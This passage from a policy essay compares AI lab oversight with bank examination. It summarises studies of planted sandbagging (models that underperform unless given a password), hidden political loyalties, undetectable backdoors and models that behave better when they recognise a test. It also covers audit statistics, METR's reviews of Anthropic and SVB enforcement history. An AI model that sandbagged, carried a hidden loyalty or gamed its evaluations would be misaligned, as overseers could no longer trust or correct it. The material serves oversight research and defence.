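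Other protections need a statute. A private agreement can't make lying to an evaluator a crime, and it can't stop a court from ordering a lab to hand over a memo it has already shown to an outsider. It also doesn't bind people who never signed it, such as a former employee, a consultant or the company that rents the lab its computers. A statute could also protect employees who speak to any evaluator the overseer has approved, even at labs that would never have offered that protection themselves.

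Criminal penalties might make staff more guarded. METR's reviewers discussed the sabotage report with Anthropic's researchers in a shared Slack channel, and the researchers might write much less there if a careless answer could lead to prosecution. Section 1517 reduces this risk by punishing only those who act "corruptly". An AI law should keep that word, so that a company could correct an honest mistake, as Anthropic did, without admitting to a crime.

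## Judging what the evidence shows about a model

Documents and interviews can show what people at a lab did. An overseer also wants to know what the lab's model will do, which no document records. To test how well auditors can judge this, researchers have planted faults in models and asked other people to find them. Auditors with deep access found some of the faults, missed others and wrongly flagged several models that had none.

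### Three kinds of claim

Suppose the lab in the test case, unaware that three insiders have trained its model to serve them, makes three statements to an examiner.

| Statement | How an examiner can check it | What stays uncertain with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct: "We ran the listed safety tests on the version we released" | Test records, fingerprints of the weights, access records, interviews | Little, unless insiders falsified every record |
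| Observed behaviour: "In 5,000 simulated disputes between directors, the model favoured nobody" | Run the same disputes on the same weights | Whether the disputes were realistic |
| Untested behaviour: "The model will favour nobody when real directors ask its advice" | No direct check exists | Whether the model behaves the same way outside tests |

The lab's past conduct usually leaves traces in several places, so an examiner who can read everything and question everyone can usually establish what the lab did. Observed behaviour is nearly as easy to check, because the examiner can repeat the test. But to accept the statement about real directors, the examiner must assume that the model behaves in real disputes as it does in simulated ones. More access can make that assumption more or less plausible, but the examiner still has to make it.

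Bank examiners make a similar assumption when they expect a borrower to do about as well as earlier borrowers with similar accounts. They can check how often they are wrong against decades of loans. For AI models, the nearest substitute for that record is an experiment in which researchers put a fault in the model, so they already know the right answer.

### Searching for planted faults

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The model did this even when its answers became worse for users. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams that hadn't been told the model's objective then investigated. The three teams with access to the weights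 and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

This result supports deep access, but only weakly, because just one team failed. The design doesn't show whether access to the weights or to the data mattered more. It also can't show how often auditors would report a problem in a model that has none, because the only model the teams examined had a real problem.

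*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added honest models. Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's ability, which could lead a lab to underestimate how dangerous a model is. A red team of three or four people at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two sandbagged unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion and padded the third to make it look larger than it was.

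A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers. In its first 160 person-hours, it could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes on the activations. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also retrain the models. The table shows the blue team's estimate of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had done | First phase | After retraining |
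|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to sandbag on many tests | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
| Oak | Trained it to sandbag on hacking tests only | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Baobab | Honest; uses too many double negatives | 92% (wrongly accused) | 92% (wrongly accused) |
| Maple | Honest; switches languages while reasoning | 91% (wrongly accused) | 49% (cleared) |
| Yew | Honest; a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% (wrongly accused) | 95% (wrongly accused) |

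The blue team judged one of five models correctly in the first phase and two of five in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. It was wrong about Cedar because the red team had trained the model to imitate a real, weaker one, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. Oak's password was the indentation of its tool descriptions, which few examiners would think to vary. Oak performed fully with two spaces and badly with the usual four.

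Retraining worked better than any other method. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, though it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tests, but a later analysis suggested that doing so would have caught Oak. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retrain a model in this way before they measure its abilities, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. This is useful to an overseer, who may be able to remove sandbagging without having to detect it.

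A hidden loyalty is harder to remove by training on correct answers. Mathematics questions have correct answers, but an examiner who doesn't know whom the model serves can't easily write examples that correct its bias. The game's results come from one blue team and a handful of models, so they don't establish a general success rate.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of faults. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or serving a particular country's interests. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated them with various sets of tools, and the most effective tools used other AI models to write many different prompts for the suspect model. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Models that learned it from documents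 were easier to catch than those that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made the task harder. An auditor's success rate on one kind of planted fault may therefore be a poor predictor of its success rate on another.

### Searching for a hidden loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report the experiment closest to the test case. They trained models of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights to serve a particular politician. When a user with extreme views proposed an act that would help the politician, such as sabotage, the models encouraged it. Otherwise they behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

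With only black-box access, auditors found nothing, even when they knew what sort of conversation would trigger the loyalty. When they knew the politician's name, their success rate was between 0% and 17%, depending on the method and the model.

Even when an automated auditor knew both the name and the trigger, its results were unclear. It brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models, but the smallest model had given similar-looking answers 70% of the time before any of this training. An examiner would therefore need an unaltered version of the model for comparison, and in the test case the two engineers may be the only people who know which checkpoint is clean.

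An examiner could in theory test every possible beneficiary with every possible trigger. Each combination took about 20 automated conversations in the experiment, so 1,000 possible beneficiaries and 100 possible triggers would require two million conversations, and somebody would have to judge the results. A short list of suspects makes this much less work, so a remark from a colleague about an odd training run could help the examiner more than unlimited queries.

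Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations into ordinary ones, drew 100 at random and asked another AI model to rate how worrying each was. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the worst rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the worst rating was. A sample of 100 would contain about 12 planted conversations in the first case and three in the second, so only 30% to 40% of them got the worst rating, though that is still enough to start an investigation.

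The three insiders would probably leave less obvious evidence. The planted conversations encouraged political violence, which a monitor can detect far more easily than bias in business memos. But Lamerton and Roger needed a training file of about 60,000 conversations to teach the loyalty, compared with fewer than 900 examples to teach a similar model to produce one fixed sentence after a password. If flexible loyalties generally need this much data, the insiders would have more to hide. The experiment didn't include white-box methods, so it doesn't show whether an examiner with access to the weights would have done better.

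### Backdoors that even the weights don't reveal

An examiner with access to all of a model's weights can still miss some backdoors. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could plant a backdoor and later tell selected applicants how to change a few details of their applications to get approval.

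Their first method works on any model that sorts inputs into categories, and it defeats an examiner with only black-box access. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce:

1. The attacker adds a step to the model that checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature.
2. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. If they don't, it answers normally.
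3. To find an input that sets off the backdoor, an examiner would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no practical computer can do.

Sending more queries therefore doesn't help an examiner find the backdoor. An examiner with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, so Goldwasser and colleagues designed a second backdoor that an examiner can't detect even with the weights.

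The second method works on a simple type of network whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers, so training adjusts only the layer after it. The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern in it, then trains the network normally on unaltered data. Anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the model's classification of almost any input by changing the input slightly. Even with the full weights and the training data, an examiner who doesn't know the pattern can't distinguish the numbers from truly random ones without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

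The cryptographic assumption is widely accepted, but the white-box proof doesn't cover today's leading models, because training changes all of their layers and could destroy a pattern hidden in the starting numbers. The proof also doesn't cover a model that decides for itself when to help someone. Any relevant subject triggers the insiders' loyalty without a secret key, so an examiner has some chance of triggering it.

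The result rules out a test that finds every backdoor in every network, assuming the cryptography holds. An examiner can therefore report that a search of the weights found no backdoor, but can't treat that as proof that none exists. The result also shows that training records can help where the finished weights can't. Choi and colleagues' proof of training data, which ties a model's starting weights to its dataset, would stop an attacker from choosing starting weights with a hidden pattern.

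### Models that recognise a test

An examiner can also be misled when nobody has planted anything, because a model may behave better once it recognises a test, as OpenAI's o3 did in Apollo Research's experiment. The examiner can also judge a model too harshly. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tests for evaluation awareness, points out that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

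A model's awareness of being tested is difficult to measure because it has several parts. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which three things varied partly independently: whether a model recognised a test, whether it acted on that recognition, and whether it had an internal pattern that researchers could adjust. A model might recognise every test and behave the same anyway. An examiner needs to know whether recognition changes behaviour, which a recognition score alone doesn't show.

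Developers often count how many times a model mentions in writing that it might be in a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares that rate in safety tests with the rate in ordinary use. The rates were similar except in one set of tests, which tried to trick the model past its safeguards. This suggests that most of the tests didn't look unusually artificial to the model, but the report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic used probes and found that Mythos Preview did this.

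More realistic tests would help. The UK AI Security Institute asks models to tell its tests apart from records of its staff using Claude Code, a programming tool. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the test environment, which designers can often remove, from clues in the task itself, some of which may be unavoidable. In ordinary use, a model has probably never had the chance to sabotage a lab, so a test that offers the chance looks suspicious however carefully designers build it.

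The examiner could copy real disputes from past board papers into the test case so that it looks like ordinary work. The model might still recognize the test if it notices that the directors in the papers have left the company, or that the decision has already appeared in the news.

Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses OpenAI's work on training models not to scheme, which reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the tests. The paper proposes that auditors limit each safety claim to the conditions they tested. An examiner could then say that a model didn't favour anyone in simulated disputes it may have recognised as tests, without making any claim about real disputes.

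### Interpretability as a remedy

Interpretability might reveal a model's disposition without relying on how it behaves in a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training probes on the activations that govern a model's decisions to predict whether it is being tested. If the probes do better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in tests, whether or not it has done so. But tests and ordinary work also differ in subject and style, so a probe might be detecting those differences instead.

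Researchers can also suppress the relevant activations and see whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic has done. A change is strong evidence that recognition mattered. If nothing changes, the model may be well behaved, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong pattern.

The evidence on probes for deception is also mixed. Lamerton and Roger cite work in which simple probes detected models with planted backdoors, but nobody had settled whether this would hold for a model trained to fool its examiners. In the UK game, probes correctly signalled deception in Cedar across many tests, which no method based on its answers alone had managed. But they also reacted to Baobab's harmless double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to use them, though its predictions would have been somewhat better if it had. Probes are therefore worth having, mainly as a reason to examine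 a particular model more closely.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. Using several methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. A model that recognises tests, for example, could pass both the fixed tests and the audits.

### What a clean audit is worth

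The value of an audit that finds nothing depends on how often such audits catch real faults. Suppose that 5% of models like the one under examination have a hidden loyalty (an illustrative figure, since nobody knows the true one), and that audits wrongly flag 10% of honest models. Out of 2,000 such models, 100 have a hidden loyalty and 1,900 are honest.

| | Audits catch 75% of loyalties | Audits catch 20% |
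|---|---|---|
| Models with a loyalty that pass | 25 | 80 |
| Honest models that pass | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| Chance that a model that passes has a loyalty | 25 ÷ 1,735 = 1.4% | 80 ÷ 1,790 = 4.5% |
| Chance that a model the audit flags has a loyalty | 75 ÷ 265 = 28% | 20 ÷ 210 = 9.5% |

A clean result cuts the chance of a loyalty from 5% to 1.4% with the better audit but only to 4.5% with the worse one, from which the examiner learns almost nothing. The reports from both audits might list the same number of tests and the same passing result, so a reader needs the catch rate to judge how much a pass lowers the chance of a loyalty.

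Even with the better audit, 72% of the flagged models are honest, because honest models are so much more common than dishonest ones. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak grounds for accusing anyone.

A second clean result from the better audit would reduce the chance to about 0.4% if the two audits' mistakes were independent. But if both audits use similar prompts and neither set triggers the loyalty, the second result adds no evidence.

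The only direct way to measure the catch rate is to audit models known to have a loyalty. An independent team could plant different loyalties in copies of the lab's own model and mix them with unaltered copies. The auditors would then examine all the copies without knowing which had been altered. The share of unaltered copies they flagged would be the false-alarm rate. In the first phase of the UK game, the blue team failed every honest model and passed one of the two sandbaggers, so a pass from that team would have been evidence of sandbagging.

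Small trials leave a wide margin of error. If the auditors catch 15 of 20 planted loyalties, the true catch rate could be between about 53% and 89%, at 95% confidence. With the same 5% starting point and 10% false-alarm rate, the chance that a model has a loyalty despite a clean audit would be between 0.6% and 2.7%. Narrowing the range would take many more altered copies, which the lab would have to keep secure and delete afterwards.

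A more serious difficulty is that planted loyalties may not resemble real ones. Researchers can plant only the kinds they think of, usually by briefly training a model directly on the behaviour. A fault that develops during months of ordinary training might be easier to find, because the model may reason about it in writing, or harder, because the fault may adapt to attempts to expose it. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

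Real insiders can also practise against the tests. The rules of the UK game forbade the red team to train its models against the blue team's probes, but nothing would stop the engineers in the test case from doing this, especially if they run the lab's own audits. They could keep adjusting the model until it passed and then hand it over. An overseer can make this harder by keeping some of its methods secret and letting the team that plants loyalties practise against the other methods. It should report a separate catch rate for each kind of loyalty, because a good average could hide a complete failure on the kind that matters.

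### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

By late 2026, METR had reviewed two of Anthropic's main claims about its models. The first was about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The second was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and METR had much more access for that review.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal site, notes that the company raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

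Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this case for METR in October, working only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

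Even after a confidential document changed METR's view of the company's conduct, the model's disposition remained uncertain. More access might have shown whether the monitoring worked, but the UK game suggests it wouldn't necessarily have revealed a well-hidden fault. An argument from limited capability is reasonable for now, but it will stop holding as models improve. METR's two November reports on Anthropic dealt with how quickly models were improving.

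### METR's reports on the pace of AI research

On November 5, METR published its assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and read internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

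METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
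| Growth in the index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it was very unsure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also reported that, without human help, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

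Access to unreleased models clearly added evidence, because their scores rule out the argument that progress made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue this. He also notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

However, the public can't check most of the reasoning and has to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

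Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that this happened midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. A bank can't withdraw a subject from its examination. The check concerned the company's conduct, and an examiner with full access to the accounts could have settled that question far more easily than any question about a model's disposition.

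The second November report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), applied these findings to Anthropic's risk assessment. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the company had apparently crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

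Anthropic's February risk report had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for its argument about automated research. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Six months later, METR could examine the company's data itself. It still couldn't give a precise answer, but it had a measured rate with a stated range instead of staff opinion. The answer also matters for the October review, because a reassurance that depends on limited capability will go out of date sooner if capabilities are improving twice as fast.

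### How much certainty an examiner needs

A defender of the banking model could reply that bank examiners can't prove much about the future either. Of the 9,880 banks whose ratings Cole and Gunther studied, 988 were in the worst-rated tenth, and only about 180 of those failed over the next two years. About 60 banks outside that tenth also failed. Supervisors still found the ratings useful for deciding which banks to examine more closely.

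An examiner doesn't need proof. Someone has to decide whether a model may be released and which systems it may control, and a measured risk of 5% or 28% is a better basis for that decision than the lab's assurance. METR's work also shows that an uncertain answer can change informed people's minds.

But the bank examiners' uncertainty was easier to tolerate. Cole and Gunther could check afterwards how many bank failures the ratings had caught. An AI overseer would have to estimate its catch rate from planted faults, which may differ from real ones. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a borrower's income doesn't change because an examiner is reading the loan file. And when a bank fails unexpectedly, its owners' capital and the deposit insurance fund absorb much of the loss. Thousands of customers may use the same AI model at once, so one missed fault could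 affect all of them, with no comparable fund to cover the damage.

An overseer can partly make up for this by acting on weaker evidence. Bank examiners do this when they ask a bank to set money aside for a doubtful loan before the borrower has missed a payment. In the test case, a 28% chance that the flagged model has a hidden loyalty would justify keeping it out of government software and from advising boards while someone other than the two engineers retrained it from an earlier checkpoint, but it wouldn't justify charges against the executive.

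## Reporting findings and forcing corrections

An examiner who thinks there is a 28% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty has to report this to someone who can take the model out of use. In banking, the examiner's own agency can act on a finding, with options ranging from a private letter to closing the bank. An evaluator inside an AI lab can only report the finding, and the lab can usually remove confidential details before publication.

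### From a finding to an order

Most findings reach a bank as a "matter requiring attention", a written request for a correction. The OCC expects each one to set out the problem, its cause, what may happen if the bank does nothing, the correction the examiners want and the bank's commitment to make it by a certain date. The Federal Reserve has a more urgent version, the "matter requiring immediate attention". Both the bank's managers and its directors see these findings, but ignoring one is not in itself illegal.

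Ratings put more pressure on the bank. The CAMEL scale that Cole and Gunther studied has since gained an S, for sensitivity to market risk. A bank still gets an overall score from 1 (best) to 5. As Tarullo explains, a bank with a low rating pays more for deposit insurance and needs permission to change its directors or senior managers. Since 1999, a bank has also needed a rating of 1 or 2 to share an owner with an investment bank. The agencies can also delay a merger over poor management, and banks often fix old problems quickly when they have a deal awaiting approval.

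If a bank still doesn't act, its supervisor may ask it to sign a memorandum of understanding, which no court will enforce. The next step is for the agency to seek a formal order by bringing charges, which the bank can contest before an administrative law judge, though most banks consent to the order. In an emergency, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to suspend it. To remove a manager, the agency has to show misconduct, either harm to the bank or a gain for the manager, and either dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. A removed manager may not work at any insured bank.

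The decision to close a bank depends partly on a fixed capital threshold. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, officials let many insolvent lenders stay open. Congress responded by requiring regulators to sort banks by capital and take stronger measures as a bank's capital falls. When a bank's equity drops to 2% of its assets or less, its supervisor must normally hand it to a receiver or conservator within 90 days.

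An AI overseer could use most of these steps. In the test case, where three insiders have secretly trained a model to serve them, a temporary order could take the model out of government software while someone retrained it. Removing the executive would require proof of what the executive did, and the suspicious test result alone would not be enough. Closing the lab would be a poor remedy because the weights would still exist and someone would have to secure them.

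The European Commission already has some of these powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine the developer for refusing. In the United States, the FTC has made companies delete models. In 2021, for example, it required Everalbum, a photo app maker, to delete face-recognition models built with its users' photos. But that requirement came from a settlement over deceptive practices, following an investigation. No US agency has a general power to order a lab to correct a dangerous model.

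### Why examination reports are secret

Anyone can read a bank's call report, but examination reports, ratings and letters about findings are confidential supervisory information. They belong to the agency, so a bank may not publish even an excellent rating without permission. The Freedom of Information Act exempts these records from disclosure. Courts also recognise a privilege that protects them in lawsuits, though a judge can override it for a good enough reason.

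A call report gives figures for a fixed date under standard definitions, while an examination report contains opinions about the bank's managers and named borrowers. Examination reports are kept secret partly because a harsh one could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and a bank that was merely weak might then fail. Secrecy also makes bankers more willing to discuss their problems with examiners. Once a finding leads to a final order, the agency generally has to publish the order, though it can delay if publication would seriously threaten the bank.

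Outsiders can rarely tell whether bank supervisors are doing their job. Tarullo notes that the public usually learns about supervision only after a bank fails. Since 1991, the supervising agency's inspector general has had to investigate any failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, but nearly all of these reports concern small banks.

The argument about depositors hardly applies to AI labs. If customers leave a lab because its model is unsafe, that is mostly a good result, and their leaving doesn't make the model more dangerous. The case for secrecy is stronger for details such as a password that triggers a backdoor, a weakness in the lab's security or a valuable training method. In the test case, the overseer could announce that the model favours an executive without publishing the prompts that reveal this.

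Labs should probably have to follow one of banking's secrecy rules, which stops a bank from quoting the favorable parts of its examination report. A lab that is allowed to publish an evaluator's praise should have to publish the criticism with it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 shows how a bank can keep accumulating findings without fixing its problems. The Federal Reserve published its own review that April and released many of the letters its supervisors had sent to the bank.

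SVB had quadrupled in size within a few years, and most of its customers were start-ups and technology companies. It put much of their money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise because new bonds pay more. According to figures Tarullo collects, SVB's securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in rates would cut their value by about 6%. The Federal Reserve raised rates by far more than one point in 2022.

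At the end of 2022, SVB reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices its equity was about −$3 billion. The rules let a bank of its size leave most of the loss on its bonds out of its regulatory capital until it sold them. Uninsured deposits made up 94% of its total deposits, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

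The table follows the supervisors' main actions as the Federal Reserve's review and Tarullo describe them.

| Date | What supervisors found or did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Six findings on how SVB managed the risk of running short of cash | SVB kept a satisfactory rating for liquidity |
| May 2022 | Three findings on weak oversight by the board, poor risk management and inadequate internal audit | Supervisors lowered its rating three months later |
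| July 2022 | SVB's cash buffer fell short in its own stress test | They apparently accepted its explanation that the shortfall was only "operational" |
| August 2022 | Cut the overall rating from 2 to 3 and began work on a memorandum of understanding | They still hadn't delivered it when SVB failed |
| November 2022 | A finding that SVB's estimates of its interest rate risk were unreliable | They planned another downgrade, but SVB failed first |

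On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and that evening the bank told regulators to expect another $100 billion of withdrawals in the morning. Regulators closed the bank on March 10, when it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

Supervisors had therefore noticed that SVB was badly run. But they concentrated on its procedures for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to its limited ability to raise cash in a crisis. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervisors had been reassured by SVB's purchases of safe government bonds. Those bonds were almost certain to pay in full at maturity, but SVB needed the money sooner.

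The examiners also gave SVB too much time. When its models showed more interest rate risk than its own limits allowed, the bank changed the models' assumptions and kept the bonds. Tarullo can hardly imagine a clearer warning. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure in earlier years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching conclusions. The published record doesn't show how much of the delay came from the examiners' patience and how much from slow approval by their superiors.

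Tarullo cautions that a decision can look foolish after a failure even if it was reasonable at the time, and that nobody writes a report on the banks that survived because an examiner intervened. Even so, a finding that stays open for 16 months at a fast-growing bank is hard to excuse.

Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital was well above the minimum, so the rule that forces supervisors to act when capital falls too low was never triggered. An AI overseer could tie a similar rule to examiners' findings. If a lab missed the deadline for fixing a problem, the next enforcement step would follow automatically unless a named official decided otherwise and gave written reasons. Action on known risks would no longer have to wait for someone's approval, though the rule wouldn't help examiners find risks they had missed.

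An AI examiner could also repeat the mistake of judging procedures instead of results. A lab may have a well-written monitoring policy, a committee to review it and minutes of every meeting, while its software misses half of what its agents do. The examiner would learn more by planting bad behaviour in the logs and counting how much the software catches than by reading the minutes.

### Whether inspections change what banks do

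A few natural experiments give broader evidence than a single failure. In 1983 the regional body that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four neighbouring states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff moved with it, leaving far fewer examiners for the associations. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that these associations then took more risks than comparable lenders and failed more often. The move is a useful test because the loss of staff had nothing to do with how risky the lenders were, though the researchers had to separate its effect from that of the oil slump that hit Texas in the same decade.

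On-site inspections also seem to change particular lending decisions. During the European debt crisis, Portugal's central bank inspected the loan books of the country's largest banks. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim et al., 2023) found that an inspected bank became about 20% less likely to refinance "zombie" companies, which survive only because their bank keeps lending to them. Banks often refinance these companies to avoid admitting a loss.

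Stricter supervision may increase bank lending, though bankers often warn of the opposite. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2024) studies banks that moved to stricter supervisors when the lenient Office of Thrift Supervision was abolished. Their lending to small businesses rose by roughly 10% after the move. Granja and Leuz suggest that the new supervisors made the banks correct poor management and lending practices.

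These results agree with Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser's study of large banks. Tarullo surveys the wider research and finds that its conclusions vary, but that on the whole supervision seems to make banks safer. He doubts that supervision is effective enough to prevent occasional serious failures.

Nobody has comparable evidence for AI labs, and there are too few labs to compare an inspected group with an uninspected one. An overseer could instead choose at random which projects inside each lab to inspect closely. If the inspected projects later had fewer incidents than the others, or fixed their monitoring sooner, that would be some evidence that inspection works.

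### Narrower discretion for examiners

Since 2025 the US agencies have been limiting what examiners may object to. The OCC and the Federal Reserve told their examiners to stop criticising banks over reputation risk, the chance that bad publicity will hurt a bank. Critics had complained that examiners used this risk to push banks into dropping lawful customers, such as cryptocurrency firms.

In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a definition of "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal basis for most formal orders. To qualify, a practice would have to be imprudent. It would also have to have already harmed the bank or be likely, if continued, to materially harm the bank's financial condition or expose the insurance fund to a material loss. Examiners could issue a "matter requiring attention" on a somewhat weaker showing of financial harm, or for an actual violation of banking law. They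 could raise other concerns only as suggestions.

The Federal Reserve published similar principles in November, directing examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documents. When a bank has a satisfactory internal audit department, examiners should generally rely on it to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem. The Federal Reserve also changed its ratings so that a large bank with one deficient score out of three could still count as well managed.

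Supporters say examiners had lost sight of what makes banks fail. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, pointed out that about two-thirds of the largest institutions had unsatisfactory ratings in the first half of 2024, although most met expectations for capital and liquidity. SVB partly supports her case, since its supervisors spent too much time on procedures. Tarullo also thinks supervisors shouldn't use their discretion to raise capital requirements indirectly or to dictate how a bank organises its management. Clearer limits would reduce the arbitrary treatment that Wills lists among the dangers of supervision.

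Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who led the SVB review, opposed the change to the ratings. The main argument against the new approach is that poor management often appears long before financial harm. SVB's examiners criticised its board and risk managers ten months before it collapsed. Under a stricter standard, they might have had to prove first that those weaknesses could do material damage, and the need for more proof was already one reason they had acted slowly. Relying on internal audit would have been particularly unwise at SVB, because examiners had criticised that too.

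On balance, telling examiners to look at the largest financial risks is sensible, but requiring more proof before they can object is likely to repeat the delay at SVB. Examiners are there largely to notice gaps that no rule covers yet. Once a gap is known, a rule can close it. In March 2026, the agencies proposed making more banks count losses on their bonds against their capital.

An AI overseer should test for harm to anyone rather than copy the financial test. A model that secretly favours an executive may do the lab no financial harm, and could even be profitable. The damage would fall on the agency and the companies that relied on the model's advice. Examiners should also be able to act on a modest probability of harm if the possible harm is large enough.

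### What evaluators may publish

Unlike bank examiners, evaluators at AI labs intend to publish their main conclusions, though the company can keep much of the evidence from the public. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help criminals and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to read the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

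In September 2026 Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI promised them editorial independence a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the private talks, who said both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

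The first of these measures would be a serious mistake, because an engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator about a manager's misconduct while a colleague listens. The second has a reasonable purpose, since an evaluator could carry one lab's methods to another, but it would make labs harder to compare and use up scarce experts. Confidentiality agreements and a waiting period would address most of that risk.

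By November the companies and several evaluators had agreed on terms.

| Arrangement | What the company can keep from the public | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies, early 2026 | Any non-public information about itself, and the fact that it had taken part if it withdrew in time | METR noted a removal only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
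| METR's November review at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed something, and whether a finding depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

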